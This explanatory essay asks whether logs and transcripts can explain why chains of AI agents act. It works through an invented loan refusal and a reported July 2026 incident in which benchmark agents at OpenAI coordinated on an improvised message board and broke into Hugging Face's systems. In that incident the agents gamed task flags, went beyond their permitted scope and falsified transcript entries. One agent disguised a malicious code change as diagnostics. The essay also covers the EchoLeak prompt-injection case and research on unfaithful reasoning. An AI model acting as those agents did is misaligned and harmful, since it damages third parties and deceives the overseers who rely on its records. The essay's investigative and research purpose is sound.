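# Can legal record-keeping duties show why a chain of AI agents acted?

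## What it takes to explain why a chain of agents acted

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a browser, a database or another agent. Most agents today run on language models, which take in and produce text. Ordinary software, called scaffolding, turns some of that text into actions and feeds the results back to the model, repeating this until the task ends. A chain of agents is two or more agents in which the output of one becomes an instruction or input to the next.

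Some chains run inside one company. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a research product in which a lead agent plans an inquiry and creates subagents, which search in parallel and return condensed findings. Others cross company boundaries. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol Google published in April 2025, lets one firm's agent delegate work to another's. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports production use in several industries, including financial services and insurance.

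When a chain of agents causes harm, an investigator has to use whatever records survive to work out why it acted. Laws on AI, finance and litigation already require firms to keep or hand over many records, but it is far from obvious that these can explain the chain's actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review of how agents acquire and pass on permissions, finds that existing audit regimes assume one application and one transaction. In a chain, however, a single act involves several agents and organisations, and its records are timestamped by different clocks.

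### What firms can record

A log is an automatically made, time-ordered record of events in a system. A typical entry might show that an agent queried a payroll database at 10:42:07 and that the query succeeded. A transcript is the full record of one agent's run, including its instructions, inputs, recorded reasoning, tool calls and outputs. A firm can easily keep logs without transcripts, since transcripts are large and often contain a lot of personal data.

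Context is everything a model had in front of it when it acted: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the request, any documents and the results of earlier tool calls. It changes during a run. Anthropic's lead agent saves its plan to an external memory because the system cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Agents on long tasks also summarise finished phases of work, so a model at step 40 may be working from a summary of a document it read at step 5. An archive that holds the original document would then misrepresent what the model had in front of it.

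Recorded reasoning is the text a model writes while working towards an action (its "chain of thought"), if someone has kept it. The firm that runs the agent often never receives this text. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide written for the older models o3 and o4-mini, says that users see only a summary of the reasoning and that the reasoning is dropped from the conversation after each turn. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that the raw text is available from the company's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but not from its hosted models. What a firm can keep therefore depends partly on whose model it uses.

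### A refused loan

In an invented case, a person with a monthly income of €4,200 applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's intake agent passes the application to an income-checking agent run by an outside firm, and that agent reports a monthly income of €2,400. The bank forwards the figure to a third firm, whose scoring agent returns a score of 41. The bank's threshold is 55, so its decision agent refuses the loan.

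With reasonably diligent record-keeping, the three firms would hold roughly the following.

| Firm and agent | Record it would hold | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, intake agent | The application, the requests it sent out, the reply of €2,400 | How the income-checking agent reached its figure |
| Income-checking firm | The request, the agent's transcript (if kept), document and database calls, the model version | The rest of the application, the score, the refusal |
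| Scoring firm | The income figure and other inputs, the model version, the score of 41 | The payslips, or any sign that the figure was wrong |
| Bank, decision agent | The score, the threshold, the refusal | What lay behind the 41 |

The gaps follow from the way agents hand work over, not from carelessness by any firm in the table. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) lists what two agents exchange under the protocol: a public "card" describing the agent, a task with an identifier and a state, messages, and the finished product, or artifact. By design, the protocol hides the other agent's tools, memory, model and internal plan. For a simple request, the answering agent may reply with a single message instead of creating a task, and the bank would then have no task number to quote in a complaint.

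Information about the application is lost at each handoff. The intake agent writes a short request, "verify monthly income, payslips attached", and omits the applicant's covering note explaining a change of job in March, so the income-checking agent never sees it. That agent may hesitate between two figures in its reasoning, but it returns only a number, with no sign of the hesitation or of whether the number is net or gross. The bank then sends the number to the scoring firm, where it looks like any other verified income. The score reaches the decision agent without reasons. Anthropic likens this kind of loss to a game of telephone and recommends that subagents store their full work somewhere and pass on a reference to it. This is sound engineering within one company, but when the chain spans several companies, it helps an investigator only if an outsider can still open the reference months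 later.

Information about model versions can also be lost. Anthropic keeps old and new versions of its agent system running side by side during an update to avoid disrupting agents in the middle of a task. If the income-checking firm does the same, different versions may handle two applicants on the same afternoon. By the time one of them complains, the firm may have retired the version that handled their case, and nobody can tell which version that was unless the transcript names it.

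### Five questions inside "why"

"Why did the chain refuse the loan?" combines five questions: sequence (what happened, in what order), authority (who or what instructed each step), context, recorded reasoning, and cause (what change would have led to a different action). These questions need different evidence, and an investigator can answer one fully and still be unable to answer the next.

Even if the three firms pool their logs, the sequence they appear to show (application, income check, score, refusal) may leave out important steps. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a log that shows an agent querying customer records and then sending an email, but omits that a policy check blocked the first version of the email and a human approved the second. Similarly, the income-checking agent might have found €4,200 first, failed some validation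 step, and tried again.

Even if the sequence is complete, it does not show where the income-checking agent got the instruction to rely on a single payslip. The instruction could have come from the bank's request, the firm's own system prompt or text inside an uploaded document. In an example from Nian and colleagues, the log contains one agent's call to an outside service but does not identify the agent that delegated the task. Such gaps appear to be common. *Authorization Architectures* cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations said they could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. Because organisations were reporting on themselves, the true share may be lower. Digital signatures help to a degree. According to *Authorization Architectures*, a signature can prove that the holder of a key passed on a task,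 but not that any human intended the particular effect that followed.

Now suppose the chain of instructions is clear, and the phrase "monthly income" came from the bank's request. The investigator still needs to know what information the agent had. A log that records a database call without the query or the returned data, another case in *Auditable Agents*, would not show this. The payroll database may have held an outdated salary of €2,400, in which case the agent copied its source correctly and the error began before any AI was involved. Even a perfect record of the agent's context would show only the €2,400, so the investigator would need the employer's own books to find out that it was wrong.

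If the transcript does contain the payslip, and the payslip lists €4,200 gross and €2,400 net, the investigator will want to know how the agent got from one figure to the other. The recorded reasoning might include a line such as "take the amount paid out". Without such a line, the investigator can't tell whether the agent confused net with gross or made a copying error.

That line still does not establish the cause, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action. Even a faithful line does not show what would have changed the outcome, such as whether the agent would have reported €4,200 if the request had asked for gross income. An investigator can test this directly by replay, which means running the same model again in the same or a slightly changed situation. One rerun proves little because, as Anthropic notes of its own system, agents behave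 differently from run to run even with identical prompts, so the investigator would have to compare rates across many runs. If the agent reports €2,400 in eighteen out of twenty runs with the original request, and in one out of twenty after the investigator adds the word "gross", the vague request is a good candidate for the cause.

In a chain, the test also has to cover the later agents. Perhaps the scoring agent would have returned 52 if given the correct €4,200, and the bank would still have refused the loan. The income figure would still be wrong, but it would not have caused the refusal. Whether the income-checking firm's error caused the refusal therefore depends on the scoring firm's model, which the income-checking firm cannot test.

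Nian and colleagues also have a list of five, which only partly overlaps with this one. Their auditor asks what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. These questions suit an audit, which aims for a verdict. But a firm can get a verdict without anyone learning the cause, for example if the auditor finds that the bank followed every rule it had.

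### Linkage, integrity and access

Three conditions determine whether the person asking any of the five questions can answer it from the records. The first is linkage, which means that an investigator can connect the records of different agents. In the loan case, the bank uses one task number with the income-checking firm and another with the scoring firm, and only the bank's files connect the two. Without those files, the two firms' records look unrelated. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that each record carry enough identifying information to make sense on its own, since an auditor may obtain only some of the records.

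Linking records of agents' calls is also easier than linking records of their decisions. Software engineers have long traced a request as it travels through many services. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) argues that agent records should instead trace a decision path, so that a reader could see both that one agent called another and that the €2,400 went into the 41. Tracing decisions is harder still when the agents' texts have merged. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) observes that no one can settle responsibility before knowing which agent produced which part of the output, and a refusal letter assembled from three agents' words doesn't show who wrote what. The loan chain has four agents, while the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, named after the platform for sharing AI models, involved more than a thousand.

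Integrity requires that the records be complete and unaltered. Nian and colleagues rank protection against alteration in four levels. The lowest is no protection. The second is append-only storage, which prevents entries from being deleted or reordered. The third is hash-chaining, where each entry contains a mathematical fingerprint of the one before, so any later edit breaks the chain. The highest is digital signatures, which let an outsider check the record without relying on the system that made it. The added delay is a weak reason to omit these protections. In a test Nian and colleagues report, a control layer that screened each tool call and wrote signed, hash-chained records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

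Completeness is harder to establish, because a signature protects only what someone wrote down. If the income-checking firm's log shows no second lookup, either none happened or the system did not record it, and the log alone may not show which. Deleting records creates the same uncertainty. Where no law sets a retention period (the time for which a record must be kept), the company decides how long to keep it. In 2025, Anthropic by default stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, and under agreements with some approved customers it stored nothing. If an applicant complains after three months, the bank may still have its records while the income-checking firm has already deleted its own.

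Access means that the person asking may see the records. The applicant, the bank, a regulator and a court differ considerably in what they may see. The bank can demand from the scoring firm only what their contract provides for, and the firm will probably regard its model as a trade secret. Fuller transcripts increase the conflict over access, because the details that would explain a decision are often personal data or confidential.

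### What an investigator would look for

Even with linked, complete and accessible records, an investigator needs some idea of what kinds of cause to look for. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from accident investigation, where analysts of an air crash examine the supervision and company practices that made the pilot's last mistake likely, as well as the mistake itself. The paper sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups.

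System factors are fixed features of the agent: its training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt and scaffolding. The income-checking agent might have seen few payslips from the applicant's country in training, or its scaffolding might cut off documents after the first page. Contextual factors are specific to the occasion: how the task was defined and which tools and information were available. Examples include a vague request, a blurred scan or a payroll service that had stopped responding. Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent then did, which Ezell and colleagues divide into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. Missing the second page is an error of observation, and mistaking net pay for gross is an error of understanding. Noticing two candidate figures but reporting one without comment is an error of decision-making, and settling on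 4,200 but typing 2,400 is an error of execution. These labels describe visible behaviour, without implying that agents have minds like ours.

Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but they arise from the other two groups. Sorting the causes is useful mainly because different causes need different repairs. The bank can reword its request, but only the income-checking firm can fix its scaffolding.

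Ezell and colleagues ask for three kinds of information to test such hypotheses. Activity logs, as they define them, record the inputs and outputs of every component, including scaffolding, along with timestamps and the model's reasoning, so they are closer to transcripts than to ordinary logs. System documentation and access covers the exact model version, a history of changes, settings such as the random seed, and, in serious cases, access to the model itself, which is needed for replay. Tool information covers what each tool was, what it returned, any errors it gave, and its state before and after use. Because much of this is sensitive, they would put only some of it in an incident report and have firms keep the rest for investigators who ask.

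They illustrate the need with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft then fixed. An email with hidden instructions could lead the assistant to reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The public advisories describe what happened, but readers cannot tell from them whether the model mistook the hidden text for a legitimate request or recognised it as foreign and complied anyway. These two failures would call for different remedies. EchoLeak involved one product from one company, and Microsoft presumably had the records it needed to settle the question internally.

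The framework is a proposal, and the paper acknowledges that the science of how agents fail is young. It is also harder to apply to chains because it classifies causes relative to one agent, so the same error can fall into different categories depending on which agent is analysed. The misread payslip is a cognitive error for the income-checking agent but a contextual factor for the scoring agent, which received bad information from outside. Each firm could honestly analyse its own system and conclude that the problem lay in its inputs or in somebody else's use of its outputs.

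### Where the decision was made

Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, argues that this difficulty is structural. Record-keeping for automated decisions assumes a bounded event, in which a model or rule is applied to inputs and produces a result. In a chain, one agent splits a goal into parts and delegates them, other agents may delegate further, and the result is a composite. Solozobov calls this decision diffusion. The evidence is scattered too, which Solozobov calls evidence fragmentation. Each agent keeps its own records in its own format, with no shared identifier for the decision as a whole. Execution logs also record only effects, such as a database call, while the grounds on which an agent was entitled to act are in prompts and contexts that systems discard when the task is done.

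The loan shows what he means. Formally, the bank's decision agent made the decision, and its part is the easiest to explain, since anyone can check that 41 is less than 55. The judgement that mattered came two steps earlier, when another company's agent chose between two numbers on a payslip. That company's log would show a routine income check completed without errors.

Solozobov also compares four kinds of system by how many of six types of evidence each produces without extra equipment. The types include the context of a decision, its logic and any human override. Systems built on fixed rules produce five of the six, mixtures of rules and machine learning three, machine learning with human review one, and chains of agents none. If partial evidence earns half a point, chains of agents score 17% and fixed rules 92%. Solozobov assigned the scores himself, without an experiment, and the test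 is strict because it gives no credit for anything a firm adds on purpose. The comparison is best read as a description of what happens when nobody plans for an investigation.

By his own account, planning would help. If every agent recorded the task it received, the limits it checked and the work it passed on, with identifiers linking each record to the one above, four of the six types of evidence would become at least partly available. But this works only if every agent in the chain keeps these records. The bank can set up its own two agents to do so, but it cannot make the income-checking firm's agent do the same. If that firm rents its model from a developer that doesn't share the raw reasoning, it may not be able to supply a full record either.

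## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

Anyone investigating the loan refusal would have to reconstruct it from fragments in three firms' files. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had far more evidence: over a thousand transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, and a copy of nearly everything the agents wrote to one another.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an AI agent can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board they had improvised inside one of the company's internal services. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the agents took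 control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July.

To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent had to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving them. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents were acting on a mistaken belief.

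### What Hugging Face rebuilt from its own logs

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes how the company, the target of the attack, used AI analysts to work through a log of more than 17,000 events. They reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials that the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoys, in hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but they would not process the log because it was full of genuine attack commands and their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house.

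Hugging Face's fuller account, released on 27 July, covers roughly 17,600 actions over five days, including 7,677 on 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that Hugging Face included lines of code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's later report is almost all text.

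On 16 July, Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack. It suggested that the model was either a commercial one whose safeguards someone had broken or an open-weight one without safeguards, and did not guess that the agents came from another company's test. Its analysts also classed some activity as decoys, which implies an attacker trying to mislead the defenders. But in the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of agents reasoning about how to evade humans. Some of the apparent decoys may have been failed attempts by agents duplicating each other's work.

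No shared identifier connected the two companies' records. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI to suspicious activity by its own agents, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on a third company's platform. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same third-party account. According to OpenAI, these matches connected the two investigations, a week after the attack had ended.

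### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had no legal power to demand records, but OpenAI gave them access under an agreement of 29 July that listed seven questions. The first six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what the agents did and in what order, how their reasoning developed, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked to add the seventh, which was whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed.

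The agreement left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. It also left out the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board. OpenAI then added about 200 transcripts and, late on the last day, a dump of 1.2 million entries. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the data were.

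They tested this on a second visit, on 5 and 6 August. In a random sample of messages, 15 concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the senders of only three among the roughly 285 transcripts they had. OpenAI searched harder and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion, a method that turned out to miss most of the agents.

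For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board, bringing the total to about 1,300.

The larger set of transcripts cleared up some basic misunderstandings. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE", a word that recurred on the board, was a stage in a joint project, but it was the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments. Even the first 285 transcripts had been more than three people could read, and the investigators discovered how much was missing only by trying to trace messages back to their authors.

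### Matching messages to agents

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. The investigators sorted and reassembled them into about 6,000 files and 63,000 messages. Many of the messages were in a shorthand that made little sense on its own, but the agents' transcripts supplied the context. When an agent posted a message, its transcript contained the command with the text, and when another agent read the board, the same text appeared in its tool call results, often followed by reasoning about what to do next. The investigators matched these records to identify who wrote and read a message and how the readers responded.

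The investigators used this to follow ideas from agent to agent. As the board filled up, one agent created a personal inbox so that other agents' replies would not get lost. Another agent had tried this about five hours earlier, but nobody had used its inbox, and the investigators believe the later agent came up with the idea independently. Afterwards, an agent looked into another agent's new inbox about seven minutes after it appeared and wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt the convention. From the posts alone, a reader would see only a series of inboxes and could not tell which agent had copied the idea and which had thought of it independently. *Agent-Native Applications* recommends records that trace decisions in this way, as well as calls.

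To cover the whole board, the investigators used a model to pick out the most important messages that agents had written and read in each stretch of transcript. The resulting database held about 110,000 messages, more than the agents had sent, probably because it included many failed attempts to post.

To estimate how complete their records were, the investigators randomly sampled 100 messages posted between 7 and 13 July, excluding file fragments. They told an AI analyst to search every transcript for the action that posted each message. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six others, it found the agent responsible but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or had a gap at that point. It could not find an author for the remaining message.

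The investigators concluded from this that agents in the dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of what agents did there. These figures are approximate, since 93 hits in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true share anywhere between about 86% and 97%. A sample of board messages also cannot reveal an agent that took part in the attack without posting. Still, few investigators of any kind of incident can estimate how much they are missing, and these investigators could do so only because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events.

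### Missing times and missing stretches

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these in the time available, so the investigators estimated them. Whenever an agent saw the time, for example by running a command that prints the date, the investigators used that time as a fixed point. They spaced the steps between fixed points evenly.

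To check the method, they hid known times and estimated them from the neighbouring ones. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. However, the tests over-represented stretches where known times were close together, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off. The estimates are accurate enough to order the main events of a five-day attack, but not always to tell which of two agents acted first.

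Some stretches of the transcripts were missing. Occasionally an agent's environment reset to an earlier state, which erased the recent part of its memory and transcript but left its messages on the board. One agent found messages it had written and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. The investigators estimate that resets removed 3–4% of the activity of agents that had found the board. Other transcripts broke off early for unknown reasons.

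The investigators also don't know why a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They suspect an outside process shut them down. The attack faded after that, and the records don't show why.

Agents also communicated outside the main board, for instance by sharing files through an external service. The investigators think, based on scans of the transcripts, these channels carried only a small part of the relevant messages.

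### The cost of reading the records

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits for free and raised the investigators' rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Like Hugging Face, the investigators at first ran into a commercial model's security filters, but OpenAI could switch these off for them. A regulator or a victim without the developer's help would need other funding and probably a different model.

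The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages and made errors that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a figure. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled it routine diagnostics, but the analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have been too harsh.

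GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have noticed. They think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, although no human team could have done the work in six days.

Some findings depend more on the AI analysts than others. A person can check a quoted line of reasoning against the transcript, whereas the figure of about 700 attackers comes from labels that a model assigned to all the transcripts. The investigators ran twelve such searches, for behaviour such as helping other agents or trying to alert humans, and for some of them had time to read only a little of the output.

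### OpenAI's control over the investigation

OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions. The investigators could not search its systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, and several times received it. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The private version contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish 30, so they paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model.

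The investigators had some protection against this. They took no fee, and OpenAI agreed from the start that they could describe the scope and terms of their work. They state at the front of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text.

Critics argued that nobody in another industry would call this an independent investigation. OpenAI chose what the investigators could examine, could cut what they wrote, and will decide whether to invite them next time. Some wanted outside investigators to have powers like those of the US agency that investigates air crashes.

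The investigators had partly conceded the point in a footnote to the report. They wrote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from letting outsiders in. They said this affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions, but that they stand by their findings.

The objection applies more strongly to what the report omits than to what it contains. The investigators published their doubts about the data and the AI analysts in detail, and their complaints about the first dataset led OpenAI to provide a much better one. However, they could not pursue questions OpenAI had excluded, and readers cannot check the rest of the investigation because they have no access to the transcripts.

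### How far the records explain the attack

The table compares what each set of records could contribute to the five questions.

| Question | Hugging Face's own logs | Transcripts and board messages at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Detailed, for its own systems | Detailed, with estimated times and some gaps |
| Authority | No answer | Which agent gave work to which, if the names were genuine |
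| Context | No answer | Mostly available, except where resets erased it |
| Recorded reasoning | No answer | Available in raw form |
| Cause | Why the break-in worked, but not why the agents attempted it | Several likely factors, with no test on the main model |

The agents falsely believed that a scorer would read their transcripts. The records of context were particularly useful because they let the investigators see that the agents had got this idea from reading the published paper on ExploitGym.

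Authority was harder to establish. The investigators could follow assignments down the chain. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that went back to the agent with PHASEONE in its name. But any agent could post under any name, and on 13 July one admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Agents then began to sign their messages, and by the end of that day 19 had published keys and signed 429 messages. Nian and colleagues rank signatures as the strongest protection for a record, but the agents had signed under 1% of the messages on the board. At least one agent also seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

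Wijk and colleagues report that humans told the agents in the prompt to use only the intended flaw and warned them that they would fail if they used any other approach. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report does not include the prompt itself.

The agents' motive remained unclear even from their raw reasoning. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks, while the investigators say the agents mainly wanted information about the scorer. An AI analyst examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' runs. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 and solutions or other runs for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. Many agents had no definite plan and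 hoped to find something useful. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The best evidence about the cause comes from OpenAI itself. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the board. The two effects may overlap, since an agent that can't solve its task keeps working and so has more time to find the board. OpenAI also reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that the model probed systems outside its tasks increasingly often as training went on, and was sometimes rewarded for it.

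After the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the system prompt and scaffolding from its commercial products, and found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. This comes closer to testing cause than anything in the transcripts. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and does not name the model it used. It also changed the prompt and the scaffolding together, so the result does not show which of them mattered.

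The investigators could not run such a test on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and barred even its own researchers from using it. This was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous model, but it ruled out replay. With access, the investigators could have told the agents that nobody would check how they had got their flags, then seen whether they still attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI has kept the model in restricted storage, so it could still allow this experiment.

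Linkage was good inside OpenAI because it held both the board and the transcripts, and a single search term was enough to find most of the agents involved. If the 1,200 agents had belonged to a dozen companies, each company would have had to run that search and hand over the results. Between OpenAI and Hugging Face, the link depended on credentials and an account name that happened to appear on both sides.

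The integrity of the records is less certain. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. The agents could have altered old messages by then, although the investigators think this is unlikely. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. These looked like small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI said it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had.

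The outside investigators had unusually generous access, but only while they were in the building. They wrote parts of the report elsewhere, without the transcripts, so they could not check some details. For example, other agents had pressed one agent to run an experiment that would probably make it fail its own task. Its reasoning suggests that it agreed, but the investigators could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

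## Experiments on reading causes from agent records

The investigators of the Hugging Face incident could not determine the agents' main motive, even with over a thousand transcripts containing raw reasoning. Fuller records might have helped, but some questions about cause may be impossible to answer from any record. Researchers have tested this by asking people and models to find the faulty step in failed runs, by checking whether a model's written reasoning mentions what changed its answer, and by rerunning models under altered conditions.

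### Finding the faulty step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures by 127 systems of agents. An algorithm assembled most of these systems, each for a single question, and they took at most ten steps. The exception was Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents whose runs took 5 to 130 steps. All the questions had known answers, so nobody could dispute that a run had failed.

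Three experts on AI agents labelled each failure with one responsible agent, one step and a reason. Each expert first labelled a third of the failures and marked the labels they were unsure about. They discussed the doubtful cases until all three agreed, then checked one another's work. The work took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure. The experts were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. Often several agents had made mistakes, and the experts had to decide which mistake mattered most. If an agent had failed to find a fact it needed on a website, the experts had to visit the site to check whether the fact was there.

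Zhang and colleagues then gave the same job to GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. When it read the whole record at once, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time. When it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it saw, it found the right step 14.2% of the time. No single method achieved both scores. On the short runs, reading everything at once found the right step about 13% of the time, compared with 19% for random guessing. On runs of more than 90 steps, every method almost always missed the right step.

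Those scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the records caused part of the difficulty. Who&When preserves what each agent wrote, but not the instructions and messages it was responding to. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that even a developer could not reliably locate the fault from such a record in at least 21% of Who&When's cases. Their own dataset, TraceElephant, has 220 failures from three systems. It stores the complete input and output of every step, along with each system's prompts, tools, design and code. Chen, Wang and colleagues gave an AI analyst different portions of this material to search.

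| Records the analyst had | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to each step | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The analyst found the right step much less often without the inputs, which make up each agent's context. An output-only record may include some of the agents' reasoning, but it does not show what information each agent had at the time. In the loan case, the scoring firm could save all of its agent's output and still be unable to show that the agent had received €2,400 labelled as verified income.

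Early mistakes were the hardest to find. In Magentic-One's runs, the analyst located 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. A bad plan may look reasonable until a later step that depends on it fails. The scores in the table also assume that the analyst knew the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, accuracy fell to 59% for identifying the responsible agent and 26% for identifying the decisive step. Investigators of real incidents often don't know the correct answer.

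The strongest models in this comparison included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. Newer models have since overtaken them, so 30% is not an upper limit. *DCFA* (2026), which proposes tracing dependencies between steps, reports that existing methods still had trouble with long records in September 2026. Even a much better analyst would have to be scored against human labels, and human annotators disagreed. TraceElephant's annotators initially scored 0.72 for agreement on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion.

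### What makes a step decisive

Some of this disagreement comes from the question itself. Zhang and colleagues call one agent's mistaken action at a given step of a failed run a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action would have made the run succeed. If several errors pass this test, they count the earliest as the cause.

The definition therefore depends on a run that never happened, which the experts who labelled Who&When had to imagine. Automated methods also commonly infer the result of this run without performing it. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), for example, a model reads the log and estimates which correction would have reversed the failure.

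Researchers also disagree about what happens in the imagined run after the correction. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later actions become correct as well. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the later agents carry on from the corrected step. Suppose the income-checking agent misread the payslip, the scoring agent independently confused the applicant with somebody else, and either error alone was enough for the bank to refuse the loan. If an investigator corrects only one error and lets the agents carry on, the bank still refuses the loan, so neither error is decisive by this test. Under Zhang and colleagues' assumption, correcting the income also corrects the later steps, so the income-checking agent takes all the blame.

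Chen and colleagues instead look for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent had the job of catching a mistake, they attribute the failure to that agent. The bank's intake agent had an application stating €4,200 and received a reply stating €2,400. By this definition, it was responsible for the failure if its instructions told it to compare the two figures. Under the rule that picks the earliest correctable mistake, the income-checking firm's agent is responsible. The two companies could agree on every log entry and still disagree about the cause, because the answer depends on who was supposed to check.

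Taken literally, "inevitable" is also too strict for agents that behave differently from run to run. A later agent could nearly always reach the right answer by luck, so an investigator has to decide how unlikely that must be before calling the failure inevitable.

*ASCon* (2026) attributes a failure to several agents where necessary, instead of always to one, and labels each agent's faulty steps and types of error. This suits a chain that crosses company boundaries better, but the labels don't show how much each agent contributed.

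### Whether recorded reasoning shows what moved the model

If an agent's reasoning reliably showed why it acted, investigators would have less need to imagine corrected runs. Yanda Chen and other researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models each multiple-choice question twice, with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a professor favoured that answer and a message presenting the answer as obtained through unauthorised access to a system. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned using the hint.

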